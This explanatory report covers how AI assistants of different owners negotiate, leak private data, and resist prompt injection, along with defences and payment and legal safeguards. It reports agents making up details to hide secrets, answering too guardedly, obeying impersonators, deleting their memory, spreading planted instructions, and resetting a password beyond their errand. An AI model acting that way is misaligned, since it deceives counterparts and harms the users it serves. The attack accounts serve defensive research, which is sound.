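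Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-BENCH*, measured how secrecy affects the rate at which two agents with different owners complete a shared job. They ran 100 scenarios, mostly between businesses. When GPT-5.1 opened the conversation, the pair completed the job 81.8 percent of the time with no secrets to keep and 71.3 percent of the time with them. The pair both completed the job and kept every secret 54.3 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three figures were 51.0, 41.3 and 30.3 percent. Two open models completed slightly more jobs under the secrecy rules than without them, which suggests that the effect of secrecy depends a good deal on the model.

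About three quarters of the worst breaches came in an agent's first three messages. Some agents were too guarded and answered so vaguely that the other side kept asking for clarification. Others invented details to replace the ones they couldn't reveal, which accounted for 41 percent of the failed jobs that Park and colleagues sampled. An assistant that isn't allowed to say why Ana is busy on Friday could make up a trip to Boston, and Ben's assistant might then plan around it.

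*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 265 workplace tasks, such as assigning jobs to members of a team. The coworkers in these tasks shared one system and cooperated, and every task could be solved without improper sharing. When each coworker had a separate agent, Claude Fable 5.1 passed on 11.4 percent of the facts that didn't belong in the task and GPT-6 Astra 11.9 percent, counting a fact if it was shared in any of three attempts. These rates are much lower than those of 2025, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Even so, in about four out of five runs, each model leaked something or missed a fact that the task required.

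Gupta and colleagues also examined which facts an assistant discloses, using a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent that could see everything. It almost never mentioned personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2 percent), but it disclosed 35.7 percent of the private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical appointment that explains why someone is unavailable from ten to eleven. Claude Sonnet 4's rate for unrelated facts was far higher, probably more because the provider's agent kept asking for them than because the model is older.

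### Remedies and what they cost

Makers can tell an assistant to be discreet, which takes almost no effort and helps somewhat. In Park and colleagues' test, the share of conversations in which agents kept every secret fell by 14.3 percentage points when the privacy instructions were removed. Telling agents to reason step by step about privacy did not consistently help.

Wang and Jiang found that instructions can also increase leaks. They gave agents tactful phrases for sensitive matters, such as "has some health considerations". Outright disclosures fell sharply, but agents began using the phrases in conversations where they would otherwise not have mentioned health at all. This raised the overall leak rate between assistants of different users. If Ben's assistant has no reason to consider Ana's health, it is better for Ana's assistant not to mention it than to mention it tactfully.

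Data minimisation goes further by giving the part of the assistant that talks to the other side only the data it needs. In Bagdasarian and colleagues' design, one language model reads the user's request before the conversation starts and selects the relevant data. A second model receives only that data and talks to the other side. If the other side asks for more, the second model has to refer the request to the user. A Gemini Ultra agent with access to everything protected 94 percent of the private data from ordinary questions, but only 45 percent when the other side invented an emergency. With the split design, it protected 97 percent from the same trick but was slightly less useful.

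Each of those conversations had one question and one answer, and the user's data came in 26 labelled fields, such as age and medication. Real data is messier. Gomaa and colleagues include an email in which a woman lists what she wants in a house, then mentions her salary, a fertility consultation and her father's promotion. The assistant needs the first part to find a house, but a program that selects whole emails would pass on the rest too.

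The method works very well for a single number. A separate program can hold Ana's limit of $150 and give the model that talks to Ben's assistant one offer at a time. The model never receives the limit, so it can't reveal it, however cleverly Ben's assistant asks.

A maker can also add a filter that checks or rewrites the text before passing it on. Gupta and colleagues tried two such filters with a single agent that had access to everyone's data, along with a small model trained in disclosure norms.

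| Arrangement | Improper facts passed on | Needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no filter | 24.8% | 97.0% |
| With the Privasis filter | 6% | 74.6% |
| With the PrivacyChecker filter | 6% | 77.9% |
| Small model trained in disclosure norms | 76.2% | 75.1% |

The filters removed about three quarters of the leaks, but also about a fifth of the facts the task needed, which in the bicycle sale could include the collection time. Giving each user a separate agent also improved privacy, but much of the gain came from agents sharing less of everything. Claude Fable 5.1's improper sharing fell from 40.3 to 11.4 percent, while the share of needed facts it gathered fell from 98.7 to 67.5 percent and the share of tasks it got right fell from 83.3 to 71.1 percent.

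The trained model did worst on privacy by a wide margin. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because the model is small, with only about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The result is therefore weak evidence against training a large model in the same norms.

Makers can also leave the decision to the person whose assistant gets the request. With the assistant Folk, a user might ask a friend's Folk to find a sushi restaurant for Friday. The friend sees exactly what the user asked and taps to approve it. Her Folk then uses her accounts to do the work and sends back only the result, so the user never sees her calendar or contacts. This way, the sister in the Netflix case would have seen the request for her code before anything happened. Approving one request is no trouble, but a dozen a day would take a lot of attention, and after a week a person might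 tap "approve" without reading.

### Judgement inside the model or limits around it

Developers now protect data mainly through the software around the model. Hylak accepts that they have to, since anyone could otherwise talk an agent into almost anything. But he thinks this won't work once agents talk to each other, because users would face endless permission requests and turn the requests off. He predicts that security will have to move into the model, perhaps with the help of classifiers, programs that look for unsafe messages. Agents would need to understand a "social contract" covering such things as surprise parties and the boundary between work and private life.

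He is right about what the judgement requires. Software can check who is asking and which account the answer would come from, but it can't easily recognise that "she's free now that the sessions have stopped" reveals more than "she's free at ten". Bagdasarian and colleagues likewise reject fixed tables of what an agent may share, because they cover only the situations somebody anticipated.

However, the test results don't yet justify relying on that judgement alone. Suppose an assistant handles 99 of every 100 sensitive questions correctly, far better than any model did in these tests. If its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting through 100 such questions without a leak is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A leak is also permanent, because Ana can't make Ben's assistant forget her address.

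Hard limits can also be finer than Hylak's example implies. His dish-soap problem arises because the tool returns the whole list of orders. A developer could write a narrower tool that answers only whether the user bought a given household item in the past month. The roommate could then find out about the soap but not about embarrassing purchases. Hylak recommends a similar approach elsewhere in his essay, when he discusses Meta's AI support assistant, which let people send a password-reset email for any account to an address they supplied. He argues that the software, not the model, should have determined which account a request applied to.

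Someone has to write each narrow tool, though, just as someone had to write a vocabulary for used bicycles. That is worth doing for questions that come up constantly, such as those about free hours and household shopping. Ordinary software can block card numbers, passwords and other facts that should almost never appear in a message. Other decisions about what to share will need judgement from a model, preferably one that sees only the data for the errand.

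Hylak also suspects that several agents with limited access would be safer than one agent connected to everything. A therapy agent, for example, could hold a lot of information about its user but be unable to message the user's colleagues. This is also a hard limit, and Wang and Jiang's results suggest that it has to be strict. Without privacy instructions, assistants of different users leaked 14 to 29 percent of the private facts in their tests. When one user's own agents passed information from one part of the user's life to another, such as from health to social plans, they leaked 40 to 67 percent. Dividing the work between agents would therefore protect Ana only if software also restricted what her therapy agent could send to the agent that talks to Ben's.

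## Messages that try to take over the assistant

A counterpart can try to get Ana's private data by asking for it, or by sending a message that her assistant mistakes for an order from Ana. Security researchers call the second method prompt injection, after "prompt", the text that a model receives. It can do more damage than a leak, because the assistant may then send, delete or buy things through Ana's accounts.

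### Orders and information in the same text

Before Ana's assistant replies to Ben's, its software combines the maker's rules, Ana's request, notes about Ana and the message from Ben's side into one long text. The model reads this text as a single series of tokens. Labels mark which part came from whom, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has learned only from examples how to treat them. Nothing in its construction stops it from following an instruction in the wrong part, such as the message from Ben's side. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) therefore call prompt injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug.

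Older software had a similar weakness. Websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a database command, so a visitor who typed part of a command could change what the database did. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. A language model has no comparable separate channels for instructions and other text.

A structured protocol avoids the problem as long as its fields are narrow. If Ben's assistant can send only a price, and Ana's software accepts only a number, Ben's assistant can offer a bad price but can't insert an instruction. A free-text field removes this protection. A form for used bicycles would probably have a box for remarks, and a model that reads the remarks is as exposed as one that reads a letter. Even A2A's Agent Cards describe each skill in free text. A program can safely store the remarks or show them to Ana, but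 they become dangerous when a model that can use her accounts reads them.

An attack can come from someone other than the counterpart. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a large public competition in such attacks, say agents come across hostile text in emails, documents and code repositories. But a conversation is especially useful to an attacker, who can see from each reply how the last attempt went.

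### Twenty researchers and six live assistants

Shapira and colleagues set up six assistants with OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal assistant. The assistants had email accounts, long-term memory and computers of their own, and they could chat with people and with each other on Discord, a messaging service. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

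Researchers could often get an assistant to comply just by asking. Two of the assistants, Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, carried out most of the commands they got from a researcher who was not their owner, including commands to list, create and transfer files. A third, Ash, ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. One researcher accused Ash of a privacy breach, said that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash gave the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and later the full text of nine.

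Another researcher took the display name of Ash's owner. Ash refused to cooperate in the channel where the two had already been talking, because it noticed that the researcher's account number hadn't changed. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that conversation and accepted the name. It then followed orders to delete the files that held its memory and to reassign administrative access. Ordinary software could have prevented this by comparing the account number with the owner's, but Ash had to infer who was talking from a name and a tone.

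In the most elaborate attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash tried to persuade other assistants to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Checking the document when Ash saved the link would not have revealed the harmful instructions, because they were added later.

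Obvious attacks were less successful. One researcher hid commands in encoded text and in a picture, but the assistant found them and refused to follow them. It also dismissed more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags. These assistants were apparently better at recognising well-known tricks than at noticing that an ordinary request came from the wrong person.

The study shows that such failures happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and the assistants had more freedom than a commercial product should allow, including unrestricted control of their computers and the ability to rewrite their own instructions.

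### Training models to rank their sources

The most common defence is to train the model to rank its sources. The maker's rules come first and the user's requests second, while text from anywhere else counts only as information. Developers train the model on many examples in which an email or web page contains an order, and reward it for ignoring the order and carrying on with the user's task.

Newer models are better at resisting these attacks. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra resists such attacks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

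How often an attack works depends heavily on how it reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that only about 0.05 percent of attacks sent directly through the chat worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that more succeeded through tools and outside content. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports robustness scores of a perfect 1.000 for connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 for function calls, in which the model requests a tool and reads the result. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, nine in a hundred function-call attacks succeeded. Messages from Ben's assistant would reach Ana's as outside content, so the chat figure understates her risk.

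Repeated attempts can also help attackers. VentureBeat reported that in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Doug and Mira, failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one attempt in 200 succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, eight would have been enough to reach that level, so the model evidently resisted some attacks however often the attackers repeated them. Even so, an assistant's maker should probably limit how many messages a stranger can send.

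Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but attackers have kept up to some extent. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their targets ranged from Anthropic's browser agent to an agent's stored memories. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in *FrontierBreach*, a test built around office work. PromptArmor works in AI security and benefits from such findings, though the direction of its results is unsurprising.

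Ranking sources is also harder when two assistants are arranging something together. Ana's assistant can't ignore every instruction from Ben's, because some are part of the errand, such as "Please ring the side bell" or "Tell me by six if she can't come." It has to follow the instructions that serve Ana's purpose and refuse the others, and the two kinds may look alike.

### Filters

A maker can also put a filter in front of the assistant. This is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads each incoming message and blocks any that look like an attack. It's easy to add to an existing product, and it stops crude attempts.

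However, an attacker needs to find only one wording that the filter misses. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, adapting their methods to each one, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. In the tests of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, adding safeguards lowered the chance that an attack succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent.

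A stricter filter would catch more attacks and also more innocent messages. "Tell me by six" is, after all, an instruction from an outsider.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) to stay safe even if hostile text fooled the model that read it. CaMeL separates the part that plans from the part that reads untrusted text. Suppose Ana tells her assistant, "Ask Ben's assistant for its best price with the lock. If it's $120 or less, accept, and put the collection in my calendar."

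1. A planning model reads Ana's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: send the question, get the price from the answer, compare it with 120, accept if it is low enough, get the time, add it to the calendar.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads Ben's answer and returns only what the program asks for, here a price and a time.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its origin. Before each use of a tool, it checks the labels against a set of rules. For example, a time from Ben's message may go into the calendar, but an email address from his message may not become the destination for Ana's documents.

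An order hidden in Ben's answer can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote all the steps before the answer arrived. The origin labels also block leaks that simpler restrictions miss. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if software only checks whether an assistant is allowed to send email, an attacker may still be able to get private data out in a plausible-looking email.

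In their own tests on a standard set of simulated errands, Debenedetti and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, a modest drop from the 84 percent completed by a system with no defence. But if Ben's answer contains a false price or a wrong time, the program will still use it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also notes that the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, a general-purpose language with features that make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information, and recommends a simpler language made for the purpose.

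Ana's main problem is that haggling is hard to plan in advance. The planning model could write a program that offers $105 and goes up in steps of $5, but it could not prepare for Ben's assistant asking whether Thursday would suit Ana better. If the model read that question to revise the plan, Ben's words would again influence it. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, by Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, makes the same objection to defences of this type, which assume that the user's request alone determines what the assistant should do.

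### One bicycle message through a firewall

Abdelnabi and colleagues let the assistant react to each message but keep the counterpart's own words away from it. Ben's assistant can write whatever it likes. A firewall on Ana's side then turns the message into a limited task language, which is a list of permitted fields and values, in three steps:

1. A language model reads the message and fills in the fields.
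2. Ordinary software checks the result. It deletes any field that isn't on the list and any value that the field doesn't allow, such as words where a number belongs.
3. The software replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1", since a name is free text and could itself contain an order. It puts the real name back when the assistant replies.

A hostile message may well fool the model in the first step. But that model can only fill in a form, and the form still has to pass the software's check.

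Suppose Ben's assistant writes:

> Ben can do $125 with the lock, for collection on Saturday, December 12, at 10 a.m. It's a Raleigh, and the chain is rusty. He's moving house on Friday, so he'd take $10 less if Ana came on Thursday evening. His sister, who is about Ana's height, found the saddle a little high. Two other people are coming to see it tonight. Which company does Ana work for? Some employers pay part of the cost.

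Suppose also that the message ends with a false order, written to look as if it came from Ana, to forward her recent emails. If the task language has fields for the price, the accessories, the collection time, the make and the state of the chain, this is what gets through:

| Part of the message | What Ana's assistant receives |
|---|---|
| $125 with the lock | price: 125; currency: USD; lock included: yes |
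| Saturday, December 12, at 10 a.m. | collection: 2026-12-12 10:00 |
| A Raleigh | make: make_1 |
| A rusty chain | chain: rusty |
| $10 less on Thursday evening | Nothing |
| The saddle is a little high | Nothing |
| Two other people are coming | Nothing |
| Where does Ana work? | Nothing |
| The false order | Nothing |

The false order, the question about Ana's employer and the pressure to hurry are gone, but so are a $10 discount and a useful remark about the saddle. The label "make_1" also prevents Ana's assistant from looking up what a Raleigh of that age usually costs, although the designers could avoid this by listing the common makes as permitted values. They could also add a field for alternative offers, but they can't add a general field for remarks, because the false order would fit into it as easily as the remark about the saddle.

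Ana also loses a warning. She would surely like to know that Ben's side had tried to get at her emails, but her assistant receives only a reasonable offer. The software could keep the original message for her to read, since she would recognise that she never gave the order and wouldn't follow it.

### How well the firewall works

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design on ConVerse, the simulated conversations in which Gomaa and colleagues measured leaks. ConVerse also includes attempts to make an assistant act against its user, for instance by exceeding the user's limits, deleting existing plans or sending emails without permission. The researchers combined the firewall with a second one, which makes the user's data less specific before the assistant sees it, so that a home address becomes "Paris area". These are the results for travel planning:

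| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with firewalls | Parts of the travel plan completed, without → with firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% → 3% | 95% → 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% → 2% | 90% → 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% → 1% | 79% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% → 1% | 94% → 98% |

With GPT-5, the firewall for incoming messages alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 55 to 1 percent. It also reduced the share of attempts that extracted private facts from 89 to 21 percent, because many of the prying questions never reached the assistant. Adding the second firewall reduced that share to 8 percent.

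Three of the four models completed more of the plan with the firewalls than without them. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest this is because the assistants had less irrelevant material and fewer manipulative messages to distract them. Travel is a favourable case, though, because hotels differ mainly in things that fit into fields, such as price, location and stars, and nobody in the test had an unusual need that didn't fit.

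The researchers examined every attack that still succeeded. In about a quarter of these cases, the assistant had made the mistake without any influence from the other side. In the rest, mostly in insurance, the provider offered a genuine product that the user didn't need. The firewall removed the sales talk and passed on the offer, as it should, and the assistant accepted it. Ben's assistant could sell Ana a second set of lights in the same way.

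A valid field can still contain false information. Abdelnabi and colleagues admit that the firewall may make deception easier, because it can reduce an outlandish story that might have made the assistant suspicious to a bare "chain: new" that won't. They suggest checking numbers against outside sources and flagging improbable ones, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris.

### What the stronger defences give up

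Source ranking and filters make a takeover less likely while still letting the assistants talk freely. CaMeL and the firewall offer firmer protection because they don't depend on a model recognising an attack, but they restrict what a counterpart's words can do. CaMeL doesn't let those words change the plan, and the firewall keeps most of them from reaching the assistant. The detail about the rusty chain passes the firewall only because somebody provided a field for it, which is how KQML's vocabularies worked in the 1990s.

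Unlike with KQML, Ben's side doesn't have to adopt Ana's task language or even know that it exists. His assistant writes ordinary English, and Ana's software converts it. Two strangers' assistants can therefore still talk without any agreement between their makers, but they lose the ability to discuss whatever comes up.

A task language also takes much less work than an ontology once did. Abdelnabi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 draft theirs from sample conversations without attacks, and the language for each subject had between 112 and 217 fields. The firewall then needs one short model call for each incoming message. But every subject requires its own language, and the approach suits open-ended work, such as writing or solving a problem together, much less well. Most of the useful content there is free text, which the firewall would have to remove or let through.

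An assistant's maker can use different settings for different senders. Ana's assistant could read her sister's messages in full and put Ben's through the firewall, perhaps letting Ana open the original if she wants to read about the saddle. This works as long as no one else has taken over her sister's assistant.

### From one assistant to the next

A hostile message can spread if it persuades each assistant to pass it on. Ash shared the link to its doctored constitution with another assistant, Jarvis, without being asked, which gave the attacker a way to influence Jarvis too. In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner reported a made-up emergency involving a dangerous man and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed all its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking about it. But an assistant in the same study refused to post a fake system notice that instructed other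 assistants to send out their identifiers and spread false news.

Assistants can pass on warnings the same way. Mira had complied with a suspicious request from a researcher. Doug noticed that the researcher had asked him for the same thing and told Mira, and the two agreed to be more careful. But agreement between assistants can also mislead them. When an email claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account, both asked that account whether it was genuine, accepted the answer and congratulated each other.

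A message spreads if each assistant it takes over goes on to take over more than one other on average, and dies out if that number is below one. Suppose each assistant that falls for the message sends it to 20 others, and each of those has a 10 percent chance of falling for it. Each assistant then takes over two more on average, so the number of new takeovers doubles with each round. If the chance is 4 percent, each takes over only 0.8 others on average, and the spread soon stops. A modest improvement in resistance can therefore make a large difference to a network of assistants, even if it does little to protect a single assistant from a patient attacker. The risk is greatest when most of the assistants run on the same model, because wording that works on one will probably work on the others.

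## From an agreement in words to a binding action

Suppose nobody has tampered with either assistant, and Ben's writes, "Yes, $120 with the lock." Before any money moves, Ana needs answers to five questions:

- Whom does Ben's assistant speak for?
- What may it promise for that person?
- What exactly have the two sides agreed?
- Does Ana consent?
- Who pays if one of the answers turns out to be wrong?

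Conversation helps with the third question, because the assistants can read the terms back to each other. It can't settle the first two.

### Why "I'm authorized to sell" proves nothing

If Ana's assistant asks Ben's whether it has permission to sell the bicycle, a swindler's program posing as Ben's assistant can give the same answer as the real one. Asking for more detail doesn't help much, since an impostor can copy details from the advertisement or make them up. An honest assistant can also be wrong about its permission. Ben may have told his assistant to collect offers without accepting any, and it may answer without taking that instruction into account.

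Constantin (2026) reports in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* that since August 2, 2026, European rules have required AI systems that phone businesses in the EU to disclose that they are not human. A restaurant that gets such a call therefore knows that it is talking to a machine, but not whose machine it is.

A digital signature, such as the one an operator can put on an Agent Card, gives better evidence. Software makes the signature by calculating a code from the text and the signer's private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code without a language model, so nobody has to judge whether a message sounds honest.

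However, a signature links a text only to a key. To link the text to Ben, Ana needs someone she trusts to vouch that the key is his, and Ben has to state what the program using the key is allowed to do.

### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds such a system from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. With OAuth, a person can let a calendar program read an airline itinerary without giving it the airline password. The program gets a token, a digital permit with limited powers that the person can cancel later.

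South and colleagues propose three tokens for an assistant:

- The **user's ID token** comes from an identity provider, such as Google, after Ben has logged in.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies his particular assistant and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The **delegation token** links the other two. Ben signs it, and it lists what the assistant may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether he has withdrawn it.

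Ana's software would check the signature and the expiry date, then confirm with the identity provider that the tokens are genuine. These checks would show that this assistant may sell one bicycle for this person, without needing to reveal that Ben would accept $100.

Many assistants work differently today. According to Instinct's privacy policy, a user may give the assistant a username and password so that it can sign in to other services. A shop then can't distinguish an assistant on a limited errand from Ana herself, and the assistant can do anything her account allows. *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* (Zeeb, 2026) recounts an impressed investor's report that, after a website blocked Instinct, it reset a password on its own to complete a purchase. A delegation token for one purchase would not have covered a password reset.

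The limits in a token must be written in a form that software can enforce. South and colleagues accept that ordinary language is the easiest way for people to give permissions, and the only way to express some of the finer points. But "private emails" can mean different things in different settings, instructions can conflict, and a hostile message can cause a model to ignore them. They therefore want a language model to translate the user's wishes into structured rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces.

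Ben might write, "Sell my bike for at least a hundred, and don't give out my address until it's settled." The model would turn this into a minimum price of 100 and a rule that releases the address only after a signed agreement. Ben could still overlook a mistake in the translation, especially in a long list of rules. But he would be checking one list instead of every conversation his assistant has.

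The limits on a permission also have to hold when one agent passes it to another. If Ana's assistant hands the payment to another agent, that agent should not get more authority than Ana gave her assistant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that let each agent in such a chain narrow a permission but never widen it. It also describes SAGA, a system that treats permission to contact an agent separately from permission to make requests of it. Ben's assistant could then accept questions from any stranger but offers only from buyers with a valid token.

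One drawback is that the identity provider can see which services an assistant deals with and build a detailed picture of its user. South and colleagues discuss an alternative called verifiable credentials, which users hold themselves and can show in part. Ben could prove that his bank had checked his identity without revealing his date of birth. But fewer existing systems support these credentials, and cancelling them is harder to arrange.

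### Number plates, certificates and ownership

Ben may not want every potential buyer's assistant to know his full name. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term "identity binding" for connecting an agent to a legally responsible person, and compare it to a car's number plate. Other drivers can't read the owner's name from the plate, but the authorities can look it up after an accident. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold Ben's name and release it only if the sale led to a dispute.

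Chan and colleagues call such systems agent infrastructure. They influence agents from outside, as traffic lights influence drivers, whereas training changes the model itself. Another such system is a certificate of facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its actions. Certificates can mislead, however. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those without its certificate. Presumably, untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate that was easy to get.

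Even with perfect proof of his identity, Ben could be selling a stolen bicycle, and most places have no official register of bicycle owners that an assistant could check. Chan and colleagues list escrow among the ways to make agreements dependable. A third party would hold Ana's $120 and release it once she had inspected the bicycle. Ana could also pay Ben on Saturday, after looking at the chain. For a sale between neighbours, inspecting before paying may help more than another credential.

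### A mandate for Ana's purchase

Ben's side also needs to know that Ana has agreed to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles this with mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a user has authorized. According to its documentation, AP2 relies on proof of intent instead of interpreting a language model's ambiguous output.

Google published the first version of AP2 in 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away and protection against someone using the same mandate twice. It also replaced the "Intent" and "Cart" mandates, which many descriptions still mention, with a Checkout Mandate that authorizes the purchase. A separate Payment Mandate, part of AP2 from the start, authorizes the payment. According to the specification of the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers checkout between agents and businesses,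 the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the terms are final, while a closed one covers a specific deal. For the bicycle, the mandates might contain the following, written here in plain words instead of AP2's code.

| Matter | Mandate | Open: Ana approves it before the haggling | Closed: her assistant signs it afterwards |
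|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Checkout | The used bicycle in Ben's advertisement, with or without accessories | A hash of the record Ben's side signed: bicycle, lock, no lights |
| Amount | Payment | At most $150 | $120 |
| Payment method | Payment | Her debit card | The same card |
| Authorized program | Both | Her assistant's public key | A signature made with the matching private key |
| Validity | Both | One purchase, before Sunday | One use, within a few minutes |

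Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out how such a purchase works when the user isn't present. Applied to Ana and Ben, it has five steps:

1. Ana's assistant drafts the open mandates. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows them to Ana for approval.
2. Ana puts her phone away, and the assistants haggle.
3. Ben's side signs a record of the final terms.
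4. Ana's assistant signs the closed mandates. Both contain the hash of Ben's record, the short code that changes if anyone alters the text.
5. Ana's payment provider checks that the closed Payment Mandate stays within the open one and issues a payment credential for this sale only. Ben's side checks the Checkout Mandate against the record it signed. After payment, Ana's assistant gets signed receipts.

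If Ben's side later produces a record without the lock, its hash won't match the one in the mandates. The procedure therefore gives both sides proof of the final terms, which a read-back in conversation does not provide.

It also helps to keep Ana's limit private. According to AP2's overview, the merchant receives the Checkout Mandate, but the budget belongs in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies. Ben's assistant would not need to see the $150. In any case, Ana's assistant presents the mandates only after the two have agreed on the price.

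If Ana prefers to stay involved, she can use AP2's second mode, in which she sees the final checkout and approves it herself. This mode needs no open mandates.

### Valid signatures on a bad deal

Suppose a hostile message persuades Ana's assistant to offer $150 for a bicycle that Ben would have sold for $120. Every signature is valid and the price is within her limit, but Ana pays $30 more than she needed to. Aviv and colleagues stress that AP2 protects a mandate after it is signed, but not the advertisements, tool results and messages that shape it. They identified 48 threats, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one arrangement of the system, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

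They had to build their own system to do this because they couldn't find a complete public deployment of AP2. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) likewise concludes that mandates are strong evidence of the facts signed in them, but don't show that the goods match what the person asked for. Mandates also work only with merchants that have adopted them. Ben is not a merchant and has no payment processor, so a marketplace would probably have to take on those roles for him.

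Spending limits can fail in a more ordinary way when an assistant agrees to two purchases at once. Suppose Ana allows $150 for the week, and her assistant agrees to a $60 helmet and the $120 bicycle at the same moment. Each purchase is within the limit, but together they come to $180. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that the checking software reserve the amount of each purchase before it issues a single-use credential. The software would reserve $60 for the helmet, then reject the bicycle because only $90 remained.

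AP2 is one of several competing schemes. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Visa has a protocol that identifies agents to merchants. According to documentation from the software vendor FARIGATE, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has taken over AP2, so it may change again.

### When two programs make a contract

In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood ask how the maker of a shopping assistant can keep the assistant's mistakes from binding a customer to a bad deal. Ana and Ben may be bound even without a signed mandate, because American law has recognized contracts between programs for more than two decades.

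The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in 49 states. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without an individual's review. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute from 2000, similarly protects contracts made through electronic agents, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A signed mandate would be good evidence of that.

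UETA's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and reasoned that people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience, and left the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

Ordinary contract law, not UETA, determines what the assistants agreed. A court would ask how a reasonable person would understand the messages. "Yes, $120 with the lock" looks like acceptance, while "That sounds reasonable, I'll mention it to Ben" does not. If the parties reasonably understood an important term differently, there may be no contract. An English court reached that result in 1864, when a buyer and a seller of cotton had different ships in mind, both called *Peerless*.

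One of UETA's two special rules on errors applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting changes or errors in what they send. If only one side follows the procedure, and the other would have caught the error by following it, the side that followed it can avoid the effect of the error. The statute's definition of such a procedure covers acknowledgments, so an agreed read-back could probably qualify. This gives makers of assistants a legal reason to adopt read-backs.

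The second rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose Ben, who has no assistant, types "$12" to Ana's assistant when he means "$120". He can withdraw if the assistant gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, as long as he reports the error promptly, returns anything he received and hasn't benefited from it.

Ana could not use this rule if her own assistant typed the wrong number, because the error would not be hers. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is usually less favorable. UETA may therefore give more protection to a person who types a message than to one who has an assistant type it.

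The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, as a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed the automated system's actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the system's actions count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose.

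Under the model law, Ben also can't rely on something Ana's assistant did if she could not reasonably have expected it and Ben knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. He should realize that something has gone wrong if her assistant agrees to pay $1,200 for a $120 bicycle, but if it agrees to $135 after she told it to stop at $130, he has no way of knowing that it went over her limit.

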